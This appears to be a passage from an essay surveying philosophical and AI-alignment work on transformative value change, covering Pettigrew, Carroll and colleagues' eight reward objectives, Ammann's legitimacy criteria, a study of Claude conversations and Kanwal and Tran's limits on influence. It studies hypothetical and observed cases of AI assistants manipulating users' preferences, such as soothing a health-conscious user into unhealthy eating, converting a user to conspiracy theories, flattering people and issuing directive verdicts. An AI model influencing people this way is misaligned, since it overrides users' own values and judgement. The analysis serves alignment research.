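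Using CEV to discover an answer also assumes that the answer already exists. Sobel's 2009 article discusses an argument by David Enoch that uses the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you would not have that reason to replace the battery. In Fred's case, there is a correct answer about where the diamond is. In the woman's case, the parliament could discover what each possible self prefers. But if there is no further fact about which self is right, as Paul's view of Mrs Black would suggest, the vote creates an answer instead of discovering one.

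We can test this by keeping the woman's ratings the same and changing the delegates. Suppose that every version of her who has become a mother prefers parenthood, however many children she has:

| Who gets a seat | Majority vote |
|---|---|
| Her present self, one mother and one childless woman | Childless, 2–1 |
| One mother and one childless woman | Tie, 1–1 |
| Mothers of one, two and three children, and one childless woman | Parent, 3–1 |
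| Ten later selves in proportion to their likelihood, if she has a 90 per cent chance of staying childless | Childless, 9–1 |

The woman's present self has to make the decision, so it seems wrong to exclude her from the vote, but she may know the least about parenthood. Giving each path an equal number of seats seems fair, but someone has to decide whether having one child and having three are different paths. Allocating seats by how likely each path is avoids that problem, but it favours whatever she was already likely to do. It would also let an AI change the vote by changing her circumstances, for instance by making childcare cheaper.

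The result also depends on the voting rule. With the three delegates in the first row, a majority chooses childlessness. The present self, the mother and the childless woman rate parenthood 4, 9 and 3, and childlessness 6, 2 and 8, so if the AI adds up the ratings instead, the options tie at 16. If the rule requires unanimity, neither option passes, and she stays childless by default.

Trading can help only when the delegates have more than one thing to decide. Suppose the mother cares most about having a child, while the childless woman cares most about a demanding job abroad. They might agree that the woman they represent should have a child and take the job. But neither delegate has lived that life. The mother may have been happy partly because she worked less, and the childless woman may have enjoyed her job because she had no child to collect from nursery. The AI could simulate a working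 mother abroad and add her as a delegate, but her vote might undo the bargain.

A parliament would be more informative on questions where changing its members wouldn't change the answer. For example, all the delegates might want the woman to stay close to her sister and pay off her debts. If they still agreed after the AI added older and younger versions of her, and versions who had taken different jobs, that would be good evidence about what she values. If the AI ran the same test on whether to have a child, it would find that her possible selves disagree, and it could tell her so without choosing between them.

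## Can the values of earlier and later selves be weighed against each other?

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes to score a life by averaging the ratings of the past, present and future selves who would live it, giving some selves more weight than others. He leaves out selves who would exist only in other lives, so the score of a childless life doesn't include the rating of the mother the person might have become. He compares a person to a university, which remains one institution while its members come and go. The present self is like the university's current head, who has to decide on behalf of everyone.

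### Three simpler answers

We wouldn't need to average earlier and later values if people's values never really changed. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster at 20 and a steam train at 90. They have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only their body has changed. Stigler and Becker explain changes of taste this way, and Pettigrew accepts their explanation for cases like this one. But it is hard to name one desire that explains what a woman wants both before and after becoming a mother.

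The best candidate for a rule is "whatever I prefer at the time", which means judging each moment of a person's life by the values she holds at that moment. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, because people would have to accept any change, however drastic, that left them easier to satisfy. The rule also has odd implications for long projects. Suppose Chinara badly wants to have written a novel, but knows she will stop caring about it once it is finished. She would never have the finished novel while she still wanted it, so under this rule she should not start. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it.

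Another possibility is to let people's preferences about their own preferences decide. Someone who enjoys spy fiction but wishes they enjoyed Virginia Woolf would then try to become a Woolf reader. Pettigrew replies that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. A woman who is now glad to prefer childlessness may later be glad to prefer parenthood. When a higher-order preference conflicts with a lower one, he sees no reason why it should take priority, since the spy-fiction reader could just as well give up the wish to enjoy Woolf.

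In a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages the book gives them, especially as they reappear later. This seems fair, since for some people a stable wish about changes in their own values would resolve the conflict between their earlier and later selves.

The last alternative is that there is one correct set of values, and that people whose values change are revising their beliefs about it. On this view, a new mother who says that holding her baby taught her the importance of family is reporting a discovery. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively better than others, since the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But this solution works only if there is a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much, and he finds that implausible.

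### Averaging values but not beliefs

Pettigrew averages a person's values over time but uses only their present beliefs. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident they are floating in outer space, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. All of a person's selves want true beliefs, so the present self can treat the others' beliefs as evidence and then rely on its own. In Pettigrew's view, values have no such shared target, so the other selves could complain of unfairness if the present self considered only its own values.

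His rule is to choose the option *a* with the highest value of:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here *s* is a complete course of events, including how the person's values develop, and P(s | a) is how likely they now think *s* is if they choose *a*. U₁ to Uₙ are the values their successive selves in *s* place on *s*. The weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1 and can differ between courses of events.

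Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise shouldn't be further than necessary from the people it represents. Suppose Omar rates a trip to the cinema at 3 and a game of darts at 6, Pepijn rates them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is a bad one, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends. If we plot their ratings on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between the three points. For any compromise outside the triangle, some point in it is closer to everybody. But the argument doesn't favour any point in the triangle over the others, so it supports averaging but doesn't determine the weights.

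### Scoring the two lives

The woman deciding whether to have a child now rates parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 6. She would rate parenthood at 9 if she became a mother and childlessness at 8 if she stayed childless. For simplicity, suppose that she is certain to get the life she chooses and that only two selves count in each life: her present self, with weight *w*, and her resulting self, with weight 1 − *w*.

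Parenthood: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Childlessness: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

| Weight on her present self | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The method recommends parenthood if her present self gets less than a third of the weight, and childlessness if it gets more.

The mother's rating of childlessness and the childless woman's rating of parenthood don't affect either score. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) argues for the same restriction, on the grounds that how you would feel about a life you weren't leading is irrelevant to what it is prudent to do. The restriction lets the method choose between the two lives even when the woman would be glad of whichever one she led. As a mother, she is glad because she rates parenthood 9 and childlessness 2, but Pettigrew compares the 9 with the 8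 she would have given childlessness if she had been childless.

He illustrates the point with two menus. The first is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by sorbet. The second is a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, followed by chocolate ice cream. You should choose the first menu, even though you will wish the sorbet were chocolate.

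Now multiply the mother's ratings by 0.8, so that she gives parenthood 7.2 and childlessness 1.6. She still prefers parenthood and would accept exactly the same gambles, so her choices can't tell us whether 9 or 7.2 is the right number. But the score for parenthood falls:

4w + 7.2(1 − w) = 7.2 − 3.2w

This is lower than 8 − 2w at every weight from 0 to 1, so childlessness always wins. The mother's ratings could also be too low, and with equal weights, raising them by an eighth would make parenthood win. So even if everyone agreed on the weights, the answer would depend on how the mother's scale compares with the others.

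Subtracting a point from each of the mother's ratings also matters. She would still prefer parenthood by seven points, but its score would be 8 − 4w, which is lower than the other option's 8 − 2w unless her present self has no weight. In a group with fixed members, taking a point off one member's ratings lowers every option equally and doesn't change which scores highest. But the mother exists in only one of the two lives, so the subtraction lowers only parenthood's score. Pettigrew therefore concludes that we have to match both the size of a point and the position of zero, as we do when converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

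### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew considers several ways to compare the values of earlier and later selves. One comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who suggested that people imagine being in one another's positions. The woman would ask whether it would be worse to be herself now and lose her job, or to be a mother whose child had lost a job. Pettigrew doubts that people can judge this accurately when the two selves are very different, and Paul's argument implies that they can't.

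A simpler rule gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Pettigrew objects that a man called Michael could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures, because each new torture would become the 0 and push the ice cream's score up. The rule can also decide the woman's case regardless of how strongly any of her selves feel. If the two lives were the only outcomes on the scale, her present self would give parenthood 0 and childlessness 1, while each possible later self would give 1 to the life she had. If her present self had weight w, parenthood would score 1 − w and childlessness 1, so childlessness would win unless w were 0.

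People could also look for things they value exactly as much as before. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri joins the police and comes to value conformity more. She says she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever, so we might use these as fixed points for comparing her earlier and later values. But the scale has to measure how much she values whole lives, and any life in which she eats ice cream as a police officer has risen in value for her because she now values being a police officer more.

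Pettigrew's own solution is to ask the later self to compare the changes in her values with gaps between her old ones. Suppose the mother says that her rating of parenthood has risen by as much as the gap between her old ratings of living near her friends and living far from them. If that gap was 5 points on her old scale, her rating has risen from 4 to 9. A second comparison, this time about childlessness, fixes the rest of her new scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. But if the mother misremembers, and the change was only as big as an old gap of 3.2 points, her rating should be 7.2, and childlessness comes out ahead however the two selves are weighted. There is too little research on how well people remember their old values to show that they can be this precise.

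### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts very few limits on the weights people give their past and future selves. He offers considerations people might reflect on, most of them based on Parfit's idea of psychological connection. A past self may deserve weight because it made sacrifices that benefit the person now, and a future self may deserve less if it is only weakly connected to the present one.

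Aneri's choice shows how much can depend on this. Suppose she rates life as a police officer at 2 and life as a conservation officer at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to rate that life at 18, whereas her rating of conservation work won't change if she chooses it. The two careers tie when her later self has a quarter of the weight:

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 6

If the later self has any more weight than this, Aneri should join the police.

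If the values of past, present and future selves count equally, a large enough change in someone's values can justify itself. Suppose a woman can either campaign against an oppressive government or learn to love it. If she campaigns, society will improve a little, and her past, present and future selves will all rate the result at 4. If she learns to love the oppression, her past and present selves will rate the result at 2 and her future self will rate it at 10. Learning to love it is then the better choice, with an average rating of 4.7 rather than 4.

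Pettigrew finds this result intolerable. He suggests giving no weight to selves with morally unacceptable values, and less weight to selves whose values are far from the present ones. His reason for the second is that people who give up their values too readily seem to have sold out. These changes prevent the result, but somebody has to judge which values are unacceptable and how quickly the weight should fall as values move further from the present ones.

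Giving less weight to distant values also favours the life that would change the woman less. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of 0.3 in both lives, and parenthood scores 7.5 while childlessness scores 7.4. If she raises that weight to 0.4 for parenthood, because the mother's values are further from her present ones than the childless woman's are, parenthood scores 7.0 and falls below childlessness.

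The result of weighting selves equally depends on how we divide up a life, so equal weights are less neutral than they may seem. If we count one present self and one later self, each gets half the weight, and childlessness scores 7 to parenthood's 6.5. If we count a new self for each of the next ten years, the present self gets one-eleventh of the weight, and parenthood scores about 8.5 to childlessness's 7.8. Pettigrew doesn't think people must weight their selves equally, because doing so could alienate them from their own decisions.

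Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that Pettigrew's theory gives people much guidance. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando would like to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours the self whose values are more similar to his current ones, he should commit to charity, which seems right. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same rule, she should commit to the portraits.

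Burri thinks it would be reasonable for Fernanda to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can allow this only because it doesn't specify how much weight each self gets. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### A new test for nudges

In later work, Pettigrew uses the weighted average to repair Thaler and Sunstein's test, under which a nudge is acceptable if people judge themselves better off afterwards. He distinguishes people's local utilities, which measure how much they value things at one time, from their global utilities, which are the weighted averages they should use to make decisions. A nudge passes his test if it is the better option according to the person's global utilities both before and after the nudge.

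This correctly rules out the nudge towards adoption for the person who always slightly prefers parenthood but would rate both lives much lower after adopting. If their present self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99 and not adopting scores 120.

The test gives a more surprising answer for someone who currently rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38:

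0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38

Childlessness scores only 12, so Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately nudge this person into a life they don't currently prefer. That conclusion would change only if the present self's values had more than about 97 per cent of the weight.

So the new test only partly solves the old one's problem. The earlier self's values now count, but a later self who is enthusiastic enough can outweigh them. The calculation is the same whether this person learned something from parenthood or simply stopped caring about everything else. To treat the two cases differently, we would have to make the weights depend on which one happened.

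For the woman with the original ratings, this test is stricter than the original test, which allowed nudges in either direction. Suppose that both before and after her choice, she gives three-quarters of the weight to her self at that time and a quarter to the other. Before she chooses, childlessness leads by 6.5 to 5.25, so a nudge towards parenthood fails. Afterwards, parenthood leads by 7.75 to 7.5, so a nudge towards childlessness fails too.

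An assistant following the new test would have to leave the choice to her, which seems right. But the result assumes that, even if she stayed childless, she would give three-quarters of the weight to the mother she would have been when scoring parenthood. The result also depends on the scale of the ratings, because the nudge towards childlessness passes the test if we multiply the mother's ratings by 0.8.

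Many people have never thought about how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew says that a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that the weights they would set favour the nudge. If there is no fact about what weights they would set, he thinks nudging would give the government too much power to shape its citizens' aims. He admits that the necessary knowledge is "hard to come by".

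### What an AI would have to measure

An AI that used this method would need several kinds of information:

| Input | Possible evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome is, and how she would rate it | Records of similar people | Whether she would respond as they did |
| A common scale | Mothers' comparisons between their old and new values | Whether they remember their old values accurately |
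| The weights she would use | Her statements and past choices | Whether an AI should follow them |
| How many selves to count, and which to exclude | None that would settle it | The whole question |

The first row raises the forecasting problem again, and it also requires a full enough description of each outcome. Pettigrew notes that the method can give different answers when we describe the same outcome in more or less detail. He proposes including everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. An AI might manage this for parenthood, but it would be much harder for someone who would spend several centuries thinking about ethics.

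The AI could supplement people's memories with other evidence about the scale. Pettigrew holds that the strength of a desire is a real feature of the mind. Stronger desires make people hope more, feel more disappointed when they don't get what they want, and take bigger risks. The AI could compare a woman's hopes and disappointments before and after she had a child. But if motherhood had made all her emotions more intense, someone would have to decide whether she now valued everything more or merely felt more strongly. Her willingness to take risks wouldn't help, because it shows only how strongly she wants one thing compared with another at the same time.

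The weights are easier to investigate. If the woman says that she doesn't recognise herself in the mother she would become, Pettigrew would take this as good evidence that she gives that self little weight. How much she saves for retirement could also be evidence of her weights. But the AI would learn from this only the weights she uses now, and as a mother she might choose different ones. Pettigrew answers that someone who makes a decision for a group has to consider the other members' values, but not the weights they would have chosen if they were in charge. This is a reasonable answer for the woman, because she is making the decision. An AI is not one of her selves, so its designers would need another reason to use her present weights, such as that she had asked it to.

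## What should an AI aim at when it can change what people want?

An AI that helps someone through a change in values can also influence which later self they become. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

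In a more troubling version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating, and she stops worrying. She is truly satisfied and approves of what it did, although she would have been horrified by it when she gave the first instruction. Her approval is weak evidence in the assistant's favour, because the assistant caused it. But the developers still have to decide what the assistant should aim at.

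### A model in which wants can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. In the standard version, a single, fixed reward function represents what the person wants.

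Carroll and colleagues' version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function. If the world is in state s and the AI takes action a, the chance of any particular next world s′ and next cognitive state θ′ is:

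T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

So one action can change both the world and the person who judges it.

In their simplest example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to normal. Bob's two selves score these actions differently:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
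| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracies earns 100, because he hates the first step and loves the next two:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

The AI therefore converts him. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases "normatively ambiguous". A designer could write a single reward function that takes Bob's cognitive state as an input, but would still have to decide whose scores to use.

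They then give a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. If those people are right, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right. Designers could add whatever distinguishes the two cases to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could do this for every situation a general assistant might face.

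### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when a person's reward function changes. A made-up version of Alice's case can show how the objectives differ, though the paper doesn't work out what each would do with her. Suppose that each week for ten weeks, the assistant either reminds Alice to eat well, does nothing, or soothes her and orders fast food. She is carefree about her health in the week after the assistant soothes her, and careful in every other week, including the first.

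| | Reminds her | Does nothing | Soothes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful Alice | 5 | 0 | −20 |
| Carefree Alice | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The eight objectives then give these results:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week, Alice as she is that week | Soothes her, for a total of 70 against 50 for reminders |
| Final reward | Alice at the end, scoring all ten weeks | Soothes her, for 100 against 50 |
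| Initial reward | Alice at the start, scoring all ten weeks | Reminds her, even if she later objects |
| Natural shifts reward | Each week, Alice as she would have been without the AI | Reminds her, unless she would have become carefree anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each week's Alice, but her values must develop as they would have without the AI | Reminds her, provided the reminders don't affect her values |
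| Myopic reward | Alice as she is now, with no thought for later weeks | Reminds her if she is careful, orders fast food if she is carefree |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Alice the designer considers the right judge | Reminds or soothes her, depending on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every Alice who could exist | Does nothing |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, limits the AI to policies that are unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every self the person could become considers them at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those policies, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve for any self without making it worse for another. In Alice's case, ten weeks of reminders would score 50 with careful Alice but −100 with carefree Alice, and ten weeks of soothing would score −200 and 100. Every mixture of the two is worse than doing nothing for at least one self, so the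 assistant does nothing, even though Alice asked for its help.

Several of the other objectives seem to treat Alice well but fail in other cases. If the assistant had met Alice when she was already carefree, the initial reward objective would lead it to keep her that way, soothing her again if she started to worry about her health one week. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Serving someone's initial wishes can also turn them into a person who hates the result. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An AI that optimises only for his initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The natural shifts objective leads to the same outcome, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. The privileged objective does too, if the designer chooses the ambitious Derek as judge. Carroll and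 colleagues list CEV as an example of a privileged reward, because it gives authority to one idealised point of view.

The constrained objective forbids the AI from influencing what people want. If the reminders made Alice even slightly fonder of vegetables, the assistant would have to stop sending them. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this objective requires the AI to do nothing. ParetoUD is also restrictive, but it allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided would be worst. ParetoUD would let an AI encourage either career, but it doesn't determine which.

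An AI that maximises real-time reward can even act against what every self wants. In another of their examples, a person's present self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and their influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both would rather the AI did nothing. But the influenced self scores both options higher, so an AI that maximises the total will keep influencing the person until the last step. Pettigrew's example of adoption, in which the change lowered a person's ratings of both lives, has the same problem in reverse. In each case the result depends on whether the two selves' scores are on the same scale.

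Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either can lead to unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Their examples are simple, but one bad case is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere. The examples don't prove that a ninth objective would fail. The comparison of Bob and Diana is more general because it applies to any objective that uses only the numbers.

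Some existing methods resemble the riskier objectives. A video recommender roughly maximises real-time reward, because it treats each click as a reward and the click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who have just read a whole response. This is closer to final reward, because a response can score well by winning over the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, for example that a person's judgement changes while they read a single response.

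### What a shorter planning horizon fixes

The assistant in the real-time version soothes Alice because it plans ten weeks ahead. If it planned only four weeks ahead, soothing would earn 10 and reminders would earn 20, so it would remind her. This suggests that an easy solution is to stop AI systems from planning far ahead.

A short horizon does help in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and an AI that never plans that far can't discover them in training. Other kinds, like soothing Alice for four weeks, are possible but don't bring enough reward within the horizon to be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues also prove a partial converse for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, where the person can't change back. If the influenced self can get a higher long-run average score than the original self ever could, an AI maximising real-time reward will influence the person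 once its horizon is long enough.

But a short horizon also hides the long-term costs of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the site less tomorrow, so an AI that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon could, however, let a system discover how to make people addicted. Final reward isn't safe at any horizon. Even if the assistant planned for a single week, it would soothe Alice, because the Alice who came out of that week would give it 10 instead of 5.

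It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a site always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then retrains its model on what users did. It chooses one video at a time, but Carroll and colleagues show that under idealised conditions, repeated retraining leads it to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

### Wants in situations the AI could bring about

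Alice's assistant can ask her what she wants today, but it can't ask the person she would be in a different life. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has described a dilemma this creates. Suppose a rich woman says she would save as much as she could if she were poor, but if she became poor, she would actually want to spend what she had. Should an AI planning for that possibility use the judgement she makes now or the one she would make if she were poor?

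Her present judgement is at least one she holds. But it is about circumstances she has never been in, and if the AI acts on it, she may end up poor, tied to a savings plan, and furious with her former self.

The judgement she would form if she were poor fits those circumstances better, but it may depend on how she became poor. She might want one thing after a medical bankruptcy and another after losing her money to drink or a bad investment. An AI with any control over the cause could steer her towards whichever set of wants was easiest to satisfy, without arguing with her or telling her anything false.

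Some of what she says is easier to deal with. If she says she would ask her personal accountant for advice, she has forgotten that she wouldn't have one, and the AI can safely ignore that remark. The dilemma concerns what remains after the AI has corrected such mistakes.

Armstrong suggests that an AI could avoid situations in which it is unclear what people's preferences would be, such as one where human minds had been copied into computers so roughly that it was uncertain whether anything valuable survived. The AI wouldn't need to avoid a future with spaceships and today's morality, which would be unfamiliar but not unclear in this way. This is sensible advice about irreversible changes to humanity, but it is less helpful to a woman deciding whether to have a child, because both of her possible lives lead to values she doesn't yet hold.

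### Which changes are legitimate?

Bob and Diana have the same numbers, so people who want the AI to treat the two differently must be responding to something else, possibly how each of them changes. Nora Ammann argues that we can judge whether a change of values is legitimate by the process that produced it, without first deciding whether the new values are good. The idea comes from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on how it came to power and not just on its policies.

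Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not, although both end up with the same taste. Finley's is somewhere in between.

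Ammann proposes two criteria to explain the difference: how far the person determined the process, and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Alice's change does badly on the first criterion, since she asked for help with healthy eating and never chose to become carefree. An assistant that held her to her first instruction forever might do badly on the second, if its constant reminders kept her careful and she couldn't turn them off.

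The criteria are harder to apply when someone agrees to a change without being able to foresee the result. A woman may freely decide to have a child, but if Paul is right, she can't know what she is choosing. Once the child is born, she can't stop or go back. Read strictly, the second criterion would make her change suspect, but hardly anyone would say she had been wronged. People can reasonably commit to something they can't safely abandon halfway.

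A less strict version would require that she knew the change was irreversible and that she remains free to revise her values afterwards. A mother can still come to think that parenthood is overrated and tell her friends so. Elsa's cult would probably stop its members from voicing similar doubts about life in the cult.

A gradual change raises the opposite problem. Suppose a man asks an AI to make him more ambitious, and it coaches him every day for a year. He can stop whenever he likes. By the sixth month he has lost interest in his friends, but he no longer minds, so he continues. He consented at the start and could have changed course at every step, so he seems to meet both criteria. But each time he decided whether to stop, he cared a little less about what he was losing.

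He could have protected himself by naming warning signs in advance, such as not having phoned his brother for a month, and asking the AI to pause if they appeared. This would protect him only from losses he foresaw. Ammann's criteria are good at detecting pressure from other people, but they don't guarantee that someone who changes freely will keep what they would have wanted to keep.

The legitimacy criteria would forbid an AI from pressing a button that made everyone peaceful unless everyone affected had some say in the change. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean forgoing changes that people would have welcomed, but thinks that abandoning it would be riskier.

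### Evidence from real conversations

Researchers have begun to look for questionable influence in real conversations with AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or lead them to act against their values. For example, some users asked whether a partner was "toxic", and Claude gave a definitive verdict and told them what to do about the relationship instead of helping them work out what they cared about.

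Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores responses for use in training. Its developers designed it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave higher scores to riskier responses.

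We would expect this from Carroll and colleagues' analysis if developers trained an AI on people's immediate approval. It doesn't prove that the AI changed anyone's values, because the study mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations. The high ratings might also reflect a genuine wish to hand over difficult decisions. But there was some evidence of actual harm, as some users sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

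In Sharma and colleagues' framework, a change or an act of deference is a problem only if it stops people from seeing the world accurately or acting on their own values. The framework is hard to apply to transformative change because someone has to say which values are the person's own. If carefree Alice orders a burger, she is acting on the values she has now and against the ones she had before.

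### Aiming at something other than preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the difficulty comes partly from treating preferences as the target. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and do so differently in different contexts. An AI can safely learn and follow a grocery shopper's preferences between quality and price. But an assistant that helps someone with their whole life for years can't rely on that person's preferences in the same way, because those preferences will change.

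Tan and colleagues consider having the AI satisfy the preferences a person would have if they were better informed or had reflected for longer. They see this as a partial solution that works when people change their minds because they have learned something or reasoned better. But after what they call "genuine" value change, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so there is no improved version of the person for the AI to consult. They also doubt that averaging the preferences of a person's selves at different times would help, because someone would have to decide how much weight each self gets, and because averaging treats a person as a collection of moments instead of a single person with a life to lead.

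They propose that an AI should follow standards appropriate to its role, as we expect doctors and teachers to. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate what that involves. Alice's assistant might then behave like a good dietitian. It would remind her why she had wanted to eat well and ask what had changed, without lulling her into contentment or ignoring her new request. It wouldn't need to know whether her earlier or current wishes were right.

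This approach is attractive because people already help one another through changes without a theory of whose values count. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation, and are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could learn to make acceptable trade-offs too. But roles differ in how much influence they permit. A personal trainer would push Diana to get off the sofa and a waiter wouldn't, so a designer who chooses the AI's role has partly decided how it will influence people. Professional standards also developed for humans, who have limited time and power to change their clients. A dietitian sees a patient every few weeks, but an AI might talk to Alice every day and have learned from millions of others what calms people like her.

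### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose to govern how they do it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set the layers against each other, for example by satisfying Alice's cravings in a way that undermines her commitment to being healthy.
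- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still support what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it shouldn't shift their preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make them more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- **Empowerment:** the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would permit the assistant to soothe Alice, since the person judging the change is the one she has become. The other constraints are meant to rule out what it wrongly permits. The assistant would violate epistemic integrity if it told her that fast food was harmless. It could truthfully say that one burger a week would do her little harm without violating that constraint, but its effect on her would still have to be small enough to satisfy bounded influence.

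Kanwal and Tran measure that effect by comparing the person's expected preferences under the AI with their expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the gap between the two at time t, the AI must satisfy both of these conditions:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

The designer sets B, the total budget, and δ, which is supposed to limit the speed of change. Suppose Alice rates the importance of her health at 8 out of 10 and would keep doing so without the assistant. If the assistant lowers her rating to 6 in the first week and it stays there for the other nine, the gap is 2 points every week and the total is 20. If the assistant instead lowers it by 0.2 points a week for ten weeks, the gap grows from 0.2 to 2 and the total is 11. A budget of 15 rules out the sudden change but allows the gradual one, although Alice's rating ends at 6 in both cases.

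The second condition doesn't distinguish the two versions, because the largest gap is 2 points in both. As written, it limits how far Alice's preferences are from the baseline at any one time, not how quickly they move. A designer could fix this by limiting how much the gap can change from week to week. But that would favour gradual change even more, and gradual change may be harder for her to notice.

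Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. Their own framework avoids this by letting the designer permit some influence, but someone has to decide how much. They acknowledge that choosing the tolerances, the baseline and the moment at which the person looks back involves value judgements as well as facts. They also want the AI to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which it has to estimate because it can't observe it directly. If Alice's two selves disagree about what well-being is, the AI needs a standard that comes from neither of them to make that estimate.

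Limits for each individual may also miss effects that spread to other people. If an assistant makes Alice more relaxed about food, her family may start eating differently too, even if they never use it. Kanwal and Tran leave such cases to future work. Tomašev and colleagues study the problem in whole populations, including how the strength of an AI's alignment interacts with social networks and changes in the environment.

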